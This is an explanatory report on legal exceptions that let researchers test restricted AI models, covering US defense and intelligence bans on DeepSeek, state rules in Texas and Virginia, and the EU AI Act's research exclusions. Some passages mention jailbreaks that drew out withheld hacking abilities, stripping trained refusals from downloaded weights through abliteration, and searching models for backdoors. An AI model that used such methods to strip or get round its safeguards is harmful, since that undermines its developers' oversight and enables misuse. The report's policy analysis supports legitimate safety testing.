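# Researchers' access to prohibited and restricted AI models: exceptions, conditions and effects

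## Which models are restricted, by whom, and why researchers need them

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that makes large language models, the type of AI that answers questions and writes computer code, and offers them mostly for free. In December 2025, the US Congress passed a defense law that orders the Pentagon to remove all DeepSeek AI from its systems (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*). In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested DeepSeek's newest model, V4 Pro, on nine sets of problems, from hacking puzzles to high-school contest mathematics. CAISI reported that the model trailed the best American ones by about eight months.

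The ban does not prohibit the test, because it binds only the Pentagon and its contractors, and CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Even within the Pentagon, the Secretary of Defense may exempt research or security testing. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products or seek an exception, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). NIST is a civilian agency, so on a plain reading the order now applies to CAISI.

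An AI model is restricted if a law, a government order or its developer keeps some or all people from using it. A research exception is a clause or program that still allows use by named people or for named purposes. A waiver is an exception that an official must grant case by case.

The V4 Pro test also illustrates why researchers would want an exception. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, its model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI used a different set of benchmarks, fixed in advance and partly non-public, and found the model closer to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before. An official deciding how much to worry about Chinese AI would get two different answers, and only someone able to run the model could tell which to trust. Ordinary use continues outside the bans. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models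 Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025.

(CAISI has a new name. President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as described by Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, and the body now goes by Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its published evaluations carry the old name.)

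### Weights and API access

CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission because V4 Pro is an open-weight model, meaning its developer posted the weights for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run and alter it. The alternative is API access, in which the model stays on the provider's servers and users send requests and receive answers over the internet.

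The choice matters a good deal to anyone testing a distrusted model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a model from another Chinese developer, CAISI downloaded the Z.ai and DeepSeek weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It sent nothing to the APIs of Z.ai or DeepSeek, or to any outside company that hosts those models.

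### Bans on using a supplier's models

Governments that ban foreign models from official use are concerned about two harms, both of which DHS named. The first is that data could reach a foreign state. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the authorities wide access to private companies' infrastructure, so a federal employee who types a sensitive question into DeepSeek's app may be exposing it to them. The second is hidden flaws in the models themselves, which DHS warned "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

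The data problem and the risk of a hidden flaw call for different precautions. The data problem arises with the app and the API, and it largely goes away when a tester runs the weights on a machine that DeepSeek does not control. A hidden flaw would still be there, because it is downloaded with the weights. CAISI's tasks include searching for backdoors, meaning covert behavior that someone has built into a system. A tester looking for a backdoor has to assume that there may be one, so it is sensible to require isolation, with measures that stop data, weights or a model's actions from leaving the test environment. However, the Pentagon ban and the DHS order both cover DeepSeek's AI without distinguishing between the app and the weights, and the DHS order also covers third-party products built on it.

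The bans also apply only to the government and its suppliers. DeepSeek's models remain widely available in the United States (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*), and the order does not cover private computers or personal use (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*). An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist in 2025, but as of June 2026 the administration was holding off to avoid provoking Beijing, according to Reuters' *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026).

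U.S. restrictions can also apply to American suppliers. The executive branch named Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the Pentagon over the limits that Anthropic set on Claude's use. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out, according to the law firm Polsinelli's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. These measures resemble the DeepSeek bans, but the dispute was over who decides how the military may use a model, which isolating the test machine does not address.

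### Models that developers withhold

Developers hold models back mainly because they fear misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it generally, judging it too good at finding security holes in software. In June the company released its next model in two versions, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strict safeguards on biology and hacking, while Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards, went to a small number of trusted organizations. This is an example of vetted access, in which a developer gives applicants it has checked a withheld model or one with fewer safeguards.

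Sometimes the developer withholds only the weights. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced that its new GLM-5.3 was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). SiliconANGLE reported that subscribers could still use the model through Z.ai's coding service during the delay. Hosted access gives a provider more control, because it can monitor its API customers, quickly add a filter or close an account, and it can do none of this to a copy of the weights on someone else's computer. Z.ai published the weights after testing with vetted security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the standing requirement at OpenAI and Anthropic that organizations register before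 using their most capable hacking models.

If the concern is misuse, conditions on research access should cover who the applicant is, what they intend to test, and where any working exploits end up. Keeping prompts out of China, the main precaution with DeepSeek's app, does not address that risk.

Anthropic also restricted Fable's help with building frontier language models, citing the danger of speeding up AI development. Critics suspected that the company was protecting itself from competitors. Either way, the restriction hinders researchers who want to measure how well Fable can do AI research.

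### Orders and export rules

Governments can also cut off a model that is already on sale. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable's release, the US government issued an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by suspending the model for everybody. The government reportedly acted on a warning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and had drawn out hacking abilities that Fable was supposed to withhold. If the reports are right, safety testing led to an order that cut off other testers as well as the public.

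Some restrictions are meant to stop another country from gaining a technology or the dangerous abilities it confers. China has the same concern about its own models and in October 2026 proposed limits on exporting some advanced ones, Chan reported. Rules based on this concern tend to depend on a researcher's nationality and location, which rarely matter when the concern is a flaw in a supplier's product. The rules may also have to cover API access. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, from American models to train their own, a practice called distillation. Beijing rejects such claims. But if distillation works as the agencies describe, some of the technology can leave a country even when the model's weights do not, and a government may have reason to look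 at how much a foreign researcher queries a model as well as what they download.

### What a refusal can tell a tester

The form of access also limits what research can find out. Suppose a tester asks a model, over an API, to turn a known browser flaw into a working attack, and gets a refusal. The refusal could come from model-level safeguards, which are refusals the developer has trained into the model, or from system-level safeguards, which are filters and monitors around the model that the provider can switch off for chosen users. The tester may not be able to tell which. The difference matters if thieves take the weights or the developer publishes them, because a trained refusal goes with the weights, at least until somebody removes it, while a filter stays on the provider's server.

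Researchers may also get answers from a different model than the one they are testing. Anthropic set up Fable to pass requests about frontier AI development to a less capable model, and at first planned to hide the switch from users. The company dropped the secrecy after complaints. Under the original plan, a researcher measuring Fable's skill at AI development could have recorded the weaker model's score as Fable's.

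CAISI avoided some of this confusion in its GLM-5.2 work by controlling which safeguards were active. It measured the ability of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in versions with system-level safeguards disabled, which the public cannot get, and their safety in publicly available configurations with those safeguards on. GLM-5.2 ran without any added filter, as it would for a person who had downloaded it, so any refusals came from the model itself. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building an exploit step by step with no stated malicious purpose.

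Tests on downloaded weights leave some questions open. CAISI cautioned that tests against Z.ai's own API might give different results, especially on security and safeguards, so its findings describe the downloaded model and not necessarily the service that most customers use. CAISI also left the model's trained refusals in place. People who hold the weights can remove these refusals, through abliteration or other techniques, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

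Evaluation, red-teaming and audit are easily confused terms. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it refuses and how it behaves. ExploitBench, a public hacking benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, gives every model the same 41 flaws in the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser and scores it on how powerful an attack it builds from each. CAISI used this benchmark on GLM-5.2. Red-teaming means attacking a model or trying to make it misbehave, with the attacker adapting along the way. CAISI has automated part of this with a system that searches for the attacks that work best against a particular model. An audit is an independent examination of a model or its developer against a stated standard or claim. A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would require independent audits of frontier developers. An auditor will often need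 a company's records as well as its model, and neither downloaded weights nor an API provides those records.

### Who asks for exceptions

Government analysts have the clearest mandate to study restricted models, but they also face the tightest rules. The White House's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results, while an analyst at the Pentagon needs a waiver to open the same files. In June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, though the GLM-5.2 assessment was still released. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, makes the Inspect software that CAISI uses to run its tests. The American bans on DeepSeek do not apply to the institute, but an American order barring foreign nationals from access would shut out most of its staff.

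Outside red-teamers work for security firms, for other technology companies or for themselves. No federal ban stops them from downloading DeepSeek's weights, unless they want to use the model to carry out a Pentagon contract. Their difficulty is with the models that American developers withhold, where access depends on the company's consent and its terms of use. They tend to want a safe harbor, which is a promise or rule that good-faith research will not be punished if it meets set conditions. A safe harbor would also serve the public, which benefits from independent testing. When NIST released its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the occasion to declare that "American AI dominates". The measurements may be sound, but readers would want someone with no stake in the competition to repeat them.

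The restrictions on academics depend on who owns their equipment, who funds their work and, in some cases, their nationality. A professor at a private university is in much the same position as any other citizen. At a public university, state rules may also apply. For example, the Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* forbids DeepSeek's applications on state-owned equipment and state-run wireless networks, but gives units outside the executive branch some latitude in how they comply. The order refers to applications, and it is unclear whether that includes a file of weights on a laboratory server. A Pentagon research contract also subjects a laboratory to the federal ban. An order like the one of June 12 would allow the American students in a research group to use the model but bar their foreign colleagues from it.

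## How US federal bans on foreign models make room for research

Section 1532 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 bans DeepSeek at the Pentagon, and section 6604 sets a second ban for the intelligence agencies. Both allow for research. A Pentagon researcher needs a waiver from the Secretary of Defense, while the Director of National Intelligence must write research exceptions into the intelligence agencies' removal rules. Two bills would extend similar bans to the rest of the federal government.

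### Section 1532: the Pentagon and its contractors

The Secretary had until mid-January 2026, 30 days after enactment, to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the Pentagon's systems and devices. As reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, the definition covers any AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer, and AI from firms that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20% stake.

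A separate, much weaker clause covers other foreign developers. It requires the Secretary only to consider issuing guidance to exclude AI from a "covered artificial intelligence company", and only if the Secretary determines that the AI poses a risk to national security. A developer is covered if it appears on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. It is also covered if it is domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or if one of those countries has unmitigated ownership, control or influence over it.

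Published summaries tend to treat the two clauses as one. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes section 1532 as prohibiting AI systems from all four countries, and so does WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Another law firm's analysis, Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*, includes the wider class of companies in the definition of covered AI. The enacted text does not support these readings. A Pentagon analyst who wants to test Z.ai's GLM-5.2 needs no waiver under section 1532 unless the Secretary has issued the optional guidance.

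That guidance could reach a growing number of developers. In June 2026 the list of Chinese military companies grew to 188 firms, including Alibaba and Baidu, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Listing can matter even for a company widely considered Chinese, because section 1532 does not define "domiciled" and Alibaba's holding company is registered in the Cayman Islands. Listing also triggers a separate ban on Pentagon contracts, although a July revision of the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) limited how contracting officers apply it to Alibaba. The contract ban probably does not stop anyone from downloading Alibaba's free weights, because downloading them does not normally involve a procurement contract.

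For DeepSeek's AI, the way around the ban is a waiver. The Secretary may grant one after determining that it is "necessary" for any of four purposes:

- scientifically valid research, as an education statute defines it
- evaluation, training, testing or other analysis needed for national security
- counterterrorism, counterintelligence or other operational military activities that support national security
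- mission-critical functions

After granting a waiver, the Secretary must take whatever steps the Secretary considers necessary to reduce the resulting risks. The statute does not list any steps, require isolation or set an expiry date. It also does not mention delegation to a lower official, so every request could have to wait on one office.

Congress has written much stricter waivers than the one in section 1532. Under the Department of Defense rule on equipment from the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE, the Secretary can waive the ban for nuclear and homeland-defense missions only once, for one year, and must certify to Congress that the mitigations are sufficient and that the Pentagon is removing the equipment. A section 1532 waiver can last as long as the Secretary chooses. This suits research better, since a laboratory tracking DeepSeek's successive releases may need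 access for several years and can't substitute another model.

However, Section 1532 does not exempt research systems outright. Congress could have included such an exemption, and it wrote a similar one into Section 1533, which sets up an assessment process for the Pentagon's major AI systems. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain in *The NDAA* (2026) that Section 1533's definition of a major system leaves out any system used solely for research, development, testing or evaluation and not yet deployed. Section 1534 promotes AI "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can experiment without affecting operational systems, but it does not create an exception either. An analyst running DeepSeek in a Pentagon sandbox would still need a waiver, because the sandbox is a Pentagon system.

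### Section 6604: the intelligence agencies

The intelligence ban is narrower and has looser exceptions. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* gives the full text. The Director of National Intelligence had 60 days, until mid-February 2026, to develop standards requiring the removal of "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from national security systems. The standards must cover systems that an intelligence agency runs itself or that a contractor or anyone else runs for it.

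Federal information-security law defines "national security system" to include systems used for intelligence, cryptology, military command or weapons, and systems that hold classified information. The definition excludes routine administrative systems such as payroll. A DeepSeek app on a personnel office's computer could therefore fall outside section 6604, though other rules may well prohibit it.

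The Director's standards must include exceptions for "national security purposes and research activities". The statute does not define research, require anyone to show that the use is necessary, or require a senior official to approve each case. The Director could add a definition or either requirement when writing the standards.

The two sections also differ in when precautions are set. The Director must write risk-mitigation standards in advance, and they apply to every use of an exception. Under section 1532, the Secretary decides on precautions for each waiver. An intelligence analyst can therefore, in principle, read the conditions before designing an experiment, while a Pentagon analyst may not learn them until receiving the waiver.

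### Two bills for the rest of the government

Representative John Moolenaar introduced the *No Adversarial AI Act* in the House in June 2025. The bill would give the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that deals with supply-chain risks, 60 days to list AI that a foreign adversary produces or develops. The Council would update the list at least every 180 days. "Foreign adversary" covers the same four countries as section 1532. A product would be removed from the list if its owner certified, with evidence, that no foreign adversary had produced or developed it, and the Council agreed.

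Agencies would only have to "review and consider" listed AI for exclusion and removal, although the bill's section heading refers to a prohibition. An agency head could then approve an exception, after notifying the White House budget office and Congress, if using the AI was necessary for one of four purposes. These closely match the four in section 1532, but evaluation and testing would not have to be "needed for national security". The bill also differs from section 1532 in leaving the decision to each agency head, who for CAISI would presumably be the Commerce Secretary. It does not require any mitigation as a condition of the exception.

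Parts of the bill would need redrafting. Agencies would have to finish their reviews within 90 days of enactment, but the budget office would have 180 days to publish the list of AI products. For up to three months, an outside laboratory working for an agency might not know which models that agency was considering for removal. The bill also refers to entities "included on the list", although the list it creates is of products.

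Senator Jacky Rosen's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* would give the director of the White House budget office 60 days to develop standards for removing the DeepSeek application from executive agencies' information technology, along with any successor application or service from High Flyer or a company it owns. The standards would have to include exceptions for law enforcement, national security and "security researchers". Agencies would have to develop and document risk mitigation for each authorized use. These exceptions closely follow those in the 2022 law that removed TikTok from federal devices.

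| | What it covers | Who decides on exceptions | Research purposes | Necessity test | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 (law) | Any AI developed by DeepSeek or High Flyer affiliates, at the Pentagon and in contractors' Pentagon work | Secretary of Defense, case by case | Scientifically valid research; evaluation and testing needed for national security | Waiver must be necessary for the purpose | Whatever the Secretary considers necessary |
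| Section 6604 (law) | DeepSeek application and successor applications or services, on intelligence agencies' national security systems | Director of National Intelligence, through general standards | "Research activities" | None in the statute | Standards written in advance |
| No Adversarial AI Act (House bill) | Listed AI from four countries, which agencies must consider removing | Head of each agency | Scientifically valid research; evaluation, training, testing or analysis | Use must be necessary for the purpose | None specified |
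| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act (Senate bill) | DeepSeek application and successor applications or services, on executive agencies' technology | Budget office, through general standards | "Security researchers" | None in the bill | Agencies develop and document it |

Neither bill has got far. The House version of the No Adversarial AI Act went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Its Senate companion went to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on the day it was introduced, and Congress had taken no further action on it by June 2026. Rosen's 2025 bill has only been introduced and referred to a committee. All of these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first. The DHS order of July already covers civilian agencies, so the bills would add less, but a later administration could withdraw an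 order more easily than it could repeal a law.

### Offline weights and derived models

An analyst might download DeepSeek's weights, copy them onto a machine with no network connection and ask the model to find bugs in code.

Section 1532 covers DeepSeek's weights as well as its app, since it does not distinguish between them. Section 6604 probably does not cover the weights, because a file of weights is not an application in the ordinary sense and a model running offline is not a service. Even its coverage of DeepSeek's API is open to dispute. The word "service" appears only in the phrase about successors, so a lawyer could argue that the existing API is neither the application nor a successor to it. Rosen's bill has the same problem. This drafting made sense for TikTok, where the app was the product, but anyone can build another application on DeepSeek's weights.

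A cautious security officer might still treat the weights as covered, because the heading of section 6604 refers to the "use of DeepSeek" and a hidden flaw in the weights would be at least as worrying on an intelligence system as on a Pentagon one. The Director could settle this by defining the term in the standards. Until then, an intelligence analyst who wants to run the weights offline would be wise to rely on the research exception rather than the definition.

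Section 1532 is harder to apply to derived models. An American company might take DeepSeek's weights, train them further on its own data and release the result under a new name. The section covers any AI "or successor artificial intelligence" developed by DeepSeek, which most naturally means DeepSeek's own next model. The American company developed the new version, at least in part, but most of its weights may have come from DeepSeek's training run, and any backdoor might have come with them. Freshfields warned that the reference to successors raises "potentially complex questions" about how far the ban extends. Given the security concern behind the ban, I expect the Pentagon would treat a lightly modified copy as DeepSeek's.

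The case for applying the ban is weaker when an American company trains a model from scratch on answers written by DeepSeek's model. Using DeepSeek this way could itself breach the ban if the company did so for a Pentagon contract. But the new model contains none of DeepSeek's weights, and it would be a stretch to call DeepSeek its developer. If DeepSeek instead takes an American open-weight model and trains it further, the result is DeepSeek's work and falls under section 1532.

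The definition of artificial intelligence includes "systems and techniques". Under a literal reading, a contractor that trained its own model with a method DeepSeek had published could be using AI that DeepSeek developed. Congress is unlikely to have meant this, and a ban on published ideas would not protect the Pentagon from leaked data or tampered weights.

### Does red-teaming count as scientifically valid research?

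Both section 1532 and the No Adversarial AI Act borrow their definition of scientifically valid research from the Education Sciences Reform Act of 2002, a law about federally funded research on schools. The definition includes basic research, applied research and "field-initiated" research, in which the investigators, not the funder, choose the topic. The rationale, design and interpretation must be soundly developed according to scientific principles.

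The education law defines basic and applied research as research that advances knowledge or practice in education. Read very literally, this would exclude a study of DeepSeek's hacking ability unless the study concerned education. That would make the waiver ground almost useless to the Pentagon, so the sensible reading applies the definition's standard of quality but not its limit to education. The word "includes" supports this reading because it suggests that the listed types of research are not the only ones that qualify.

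A structured evaluation should meet this standard fairly easily. A tester who fixes the tasks in advance, runs several models under the same conditions and reports the uncertainty has a rationale, a design and a basis for interpretation. Red-teaming varies more. An automated search that tries a set number of attacks on each model and records the success rate resembles an experiment. Three skilled people who spend a week trying to break a model however they can may find something more important, but their approach is harder to call a research design, and if they find nothing, it is hard to know what to conclude.

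A Pentagon red team would therefore do better to rely on the waiver ground for "evaluation, training, testing, or other analysis needed for national security". The phrase "needed for national security" might apply only to "other analysis", in which case any evaluation or test would qualify, or it might apply to the whole list. The second reading seems more natural, because the word "other" suggests that the earlier items are also forms of analysis needed for national security. On that reading, searching a model for backdoors that adversaries could use against American forces easily qualifies. A study of whether DeepSeek's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers might not, and would have to qualify as scientifically valid research instead.

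The House bill avoids the problem by leaving out the national security phrase, so a civilian agency could approve a test of a Chinese model's medical advice without presenting it as a defense matter. Rosen's bill would create a different problem because its exception depends on who is doing the work. It would cover a red-teamer, who is clearly a security researcher, but probably not a political scientist measuring censorship in DeepSeek's answers, unless the agency could describe the project as a national security activity. Section 6604 would accommodate both because it leaves "research activities" undefined.

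### A university laboratory with a Pentagon contract

If a university laboratory with a Pentagon contract wants to test DeepSeek's weights on its own computing cluster, the relevant rule is the one for contractors. It prohibits the use of covered AI during the contract period "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the Pentagon. The order to remove DeepSeek from Pentagon systems does not apply, because the cluster belongs to the university.

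Whether the ban applies depends on what the test is for. If a university has a Pentagon contract for radar research and a different team there tests DeepSeek with money from a private foundation, the university needs no waiver, because it is not using DeepSeek to perform the contract. The university would still be wise to keep separate accounts, staff records and storage for the two projects, so that it can show they did not mix.

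If the contract pays the laboratory to compare Chinese and American models, running DeepSeek is part of the job, so the ban applies. The ban also applies to a student who asks DeepSeek to write some of the software that the laboratory will deliver to the Pentagon, because the student is using it to perform the contract, even if nobody planned to study the model. It probably also applies to a researcher who runs DeepSeek as one of several baselines in a paper the contract funds.

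Some cases fall between these. Suppose the Pentagon-funded team cites the foundation-funded team's test results in its report. Citing a published result is not using a model, and nobody was using DeepSeek for the contract when the tests were run. But if the Pentagon-funded team asked for the tests because it needed the results, the separation starts to look artificial. The phrase "with respect to" is broad enough that a cautious university lawyer might worry it covers those tests.

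Whether the ban covers a laboratory may also depend on how the Pentagon funds it. Much Pentagon money reaches universities as grants, which federal law distinguishes from procurement contracts. Section 1532 refers only to contractors and contracts, so a laboratory funded by a grant may be outside the ban unless the Pentagon adds a similar condition to the grant. The statute does not mention subcontractors, but Freshfields expects the Pentagon to require certifications from them too, exposing them to possible liability under the False Claims Act, which penalizes false claims for government money.

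If the contract does involve testing DeepSeek and the laboratory asks for a waiver, its strongest ground is that the evaluation is needed for national security. The Pentagon is paying for the work, which is decent evidence that somebody there thinks so. Scientifically valid research would be a good alternative ground, especially if the laboratory attaches a written protocol.

Showing that the waiver is necessary may be harder. If the laboratory is studying DeepSeek itself, no other model will do. If it is developing a new method for detecting backdoors and needs an open-weight model to test it on, an official could reasonably ask why it can't use an American one, or even GLM-5.2. The application should explain what the laboratory could not learn without DeepSeek. It should also propose precautions, since the Secretary has to choose some and the statute gives no examples. Section 1532 does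 not set out an application procedure, so the laboratory would presumably start with its contracting officer.

If the waiver is refused or never comes, the laboratory can still run the test outside the contract with other funding. The Pentagon would lose the right to direct the work and perhaps early access to the results, and the model weights would still be on the same university cluster.

A laboratory under contract to a civilian agency would face different terms. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, had proposed a clause requiring contractors to use "only American AI Systems". According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, the revised proposal would instead require them to maximize their use of large language models from American companies free of foreign control. This leaves more room to study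 Chinese models, though a new DeepSeek statute could reduce it. In February 2025, the law-firm blog post *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* warned that procurement regulators could extend a federal ban to all contractors, possibly including those with very small contracts.

### Guidance so far and the 2027 defense bill

No guidance or waiver under section 1532 appears to be public. The June 2026 version of the Department of Defense's contracting rule lists the statutes it implements, including two about Chinese military companies but not section 1532. The contractor ban took effect without a regulation, so laboratories must comply whether or not their contracts mention it.

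The Pentagon may have granted waivers without making them public, because section 1532 does not require it to announce them. Basumallik and colleagues had the same difficulty with another part of the act. By the end of June 2026, nearly three months after the deadline, they could find no public sign of whether the Pentagon had set up a required committee on advanced AI. Section 6604 likewise does not require the Director of National Intelligence to publish the intelligence standards, so an outside researcher may have to ask the agency sponsoring the work what they contain.

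Congress may soon change section 1532. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defense act, while the Senate version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes how both chambers are adding restrictions on where the Pentagon gets its supplies.

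The House text ahead of the floor vote included a section 1522, whose heading refers to a "requirement" for guidance and a prohibition on AI from certain companies. Under current law, the Secretary only has to consider such guidance. If the section does what its heading suggests, Pentagon researchers would need permission to use models from Z.ai, Alibaba and many other developers, as well as DeepSeek. Their access would then depend largely on the waiver clause. The existing waiver extends to contractors' use of AI that the optional guidance excludes, so a simple amendment to section 1532 could keep it in place. A freestanding ban would need its own waiver clause.

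The heading of section 1651 in the Senate's version, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), refers to "improvements" to the same guidance and prohibition, which could mean a wider ban, an easier waiver or both. Two neighboring sections appear relevant to derived models. One concerns "derived sourcing requirements" for AI outputs, and the other an AI "bill of materials", which usually means an inventory of a product's components. If the inventory recorded which weights a product was built from, it would help a contractor discover that an American-branded model was derived from a DeepSeek model.

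Changes to section 6604 could come through a separate bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which is on the Senate's calendar.

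## Research exceptions in US states, Europe and elsewhere

A professor with a Pentagon contract can avoid section 1532 by paying for a DeepSeek experiment with money unrelated to the contract. Separate funding does not avoid the ban at a public university in Texas, because the state's ban applies to the university's own computers and networks regardless of who funds the research.

### Texas and its public universities

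The Texas ban began in December 2022, when Governor Greg Abbott directed state agencies to remove TikTok from state devices and networks. The state's Department of Information Resources (DIR) now maintains a longer list of prohibited technologies, to which Texas added DeepSeek in early 2025. The press release *Governor Abbott Updates Texas' Prohibited Technologies List* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) announced further restrictions on hardware, AI and software affiliated with China or its Communist Party.

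The Texas Department of Transportation's version, the *Prohibited Technologies List* (2026), names Alibaba, Baidu, Baichuan and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as well as DeepSeek, and also covers their subsidiaries and affiliates. Texas therefore restricts some models that section 1532 does not. For example, a researcher at a Texas state university probably needs an exception to run Alibaba's free weights.

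The Texas rules clearly cover public universities. A 2024 executive order on foreign adversaries applies to them by name, according to the University of Houston's *Prohibited Technologies*. Houston applies its purchasing restrictions to every type of fund, so a professor there could not avoid them by buying API credits with a foundation grant. The Texas A&M System's *Prohibited Technology* (2026) extends that system's regulation to contractors, interns and anyone who uses a member university's network, so a visitor with a private laptop has to comply while connected to it.

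Texas allows exceptions but leaves much of the detail to each institution. According to Hoodline's *Abbott Cracks Down on China-Linked Tech, Orders AI Purge From Texas Devices* (2026), DIR's guidance lets an agency make exceptions only for specific purposes, such as law enforcement investigations or "other legitimate uses", and the agency's head must approve them and report them to DIR. Hoodline's summary does not mention research by name, but Texas A&M treats it as a valid ground. The university's slides on the exception process, *Texas Prohibited Technologies* (2024), include "Research in which a Prohibited Technology is critical to the project", provided that an approved technology control plan protects the campus's research security, data and networks.

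The word "critical" has much the same effect as "necessary" in section 1532, so a study of DeepSeek itself should qualify more easily than one that uses the model as a baseline. The slides predate DeepSeek's listing, but the Texas A&M System's current regulation still begins its ban with "Except where approved exceptions apply".

A separate Texas statute covers Chinese social media apps and permits exceptions only for law enforcement and information security work. The Texas A&M System's *Updated Prohibited Tech Guidance* (2025) marks RedNote and Lemon8, but not DeepSeek, as subject to that statute. A political scientist at Texas A&M could therefore apply for an exception to study what DeepSeek's model refuses to discuss, but not what RedNote removes from its feed.

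Some universities have stricter rules than state law requires. Texas State University's *Standards for Technologies Prohibited by Regulation* (2022) and Lamar University's *Standards for Technologies Prohibited by Regulation* (2023) allow only the university's president to grant an exception for a prohibited technology, and allow no exceptions for the social media apps, even where the statute would. Sending each request to the president is manageable if requests are rare, but would not suit a security laboratory that wants to test every new Chinese release within days. The University of Texas at Arlington told its staff in an undated notice, which may concern the original TikTok ban, that it had requested exceptions for teaching and research and was still waiting for the University of Texas System to decide.

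It is also unclear whether a researcher needs an exception to run DeepSeek's weights. In February 2025 the Texas A&M System noted that DIR had not clarified whether the ban included the open-source model. The system was blocking DeepSeek's domains, and UT Austin's *Prohibited Technology and Covered Applications* dates the university's own block to the end of that month. Blocking the domains cuts off the app and the API but doesn't prevent someone from downloading the weights from Hugging Face. TxDOT's later list includes DeepSeek among prohibited developers, which suggests a broader ban, since DeepSeek developed the weights as well as the app. Virginia's order doesn't settle the question either, and a careful laboratory in either state would ask before downloading the weights.

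### The EU AI Act's research exclusions

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits particular practices, whoever made the model, and the Act does not restrict models by country of origin. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes these as manipulative, exploitative, social control and surveillance practices, and says the prohibitions have applied since February 2, 2025. The prohibited practices include scoring citizens on their social behavior and inferring employees' emotions at work. Article 5 covers selling a system for these practices, putting it into service and using it.

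Two clauses in Article 2 take research outside the Act altogether. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which prints the Act with this year's changes marked, leaves both untouched:

- Article 2(6) excludes any system or model that someone built and put into service only for scientific research and development. The exclusion extends to whatever the system or model produces.
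- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any AI system or model before its release, meaning before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. The work must comply with other EU law, and testing in real-world conditions does not qualify.

Researchers don't have to apply for either exclusion, and the Act has no register of approved researchers. A company's engineers can rely on Article 2(8) as readily as a professor can.

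These clauses allow someone to build a system whose use the Act prohibits. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* concludes that the general exclusions still permit otherwise prohibited practices in research, testing and development. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) gives a similar summary of the research section in the official guidance, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines do not bind courts, but the text of Article 2 is fairly plain. A team could build a social scoring system, run it on invented records and measure whom it treats unfairly. The team would lose the protection of Article 2(8) if it tried the system on real welfare claimants.

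Publishing the system is riskier. The Act defines placing on the market as the first supply of a system in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free. A university that posts its weights for other academics can argue that this is not a commercial activity, while a start-up that does the same probably cannot. The Act's exclusion for open-source systems does not apply to systems that fall under Article 5.

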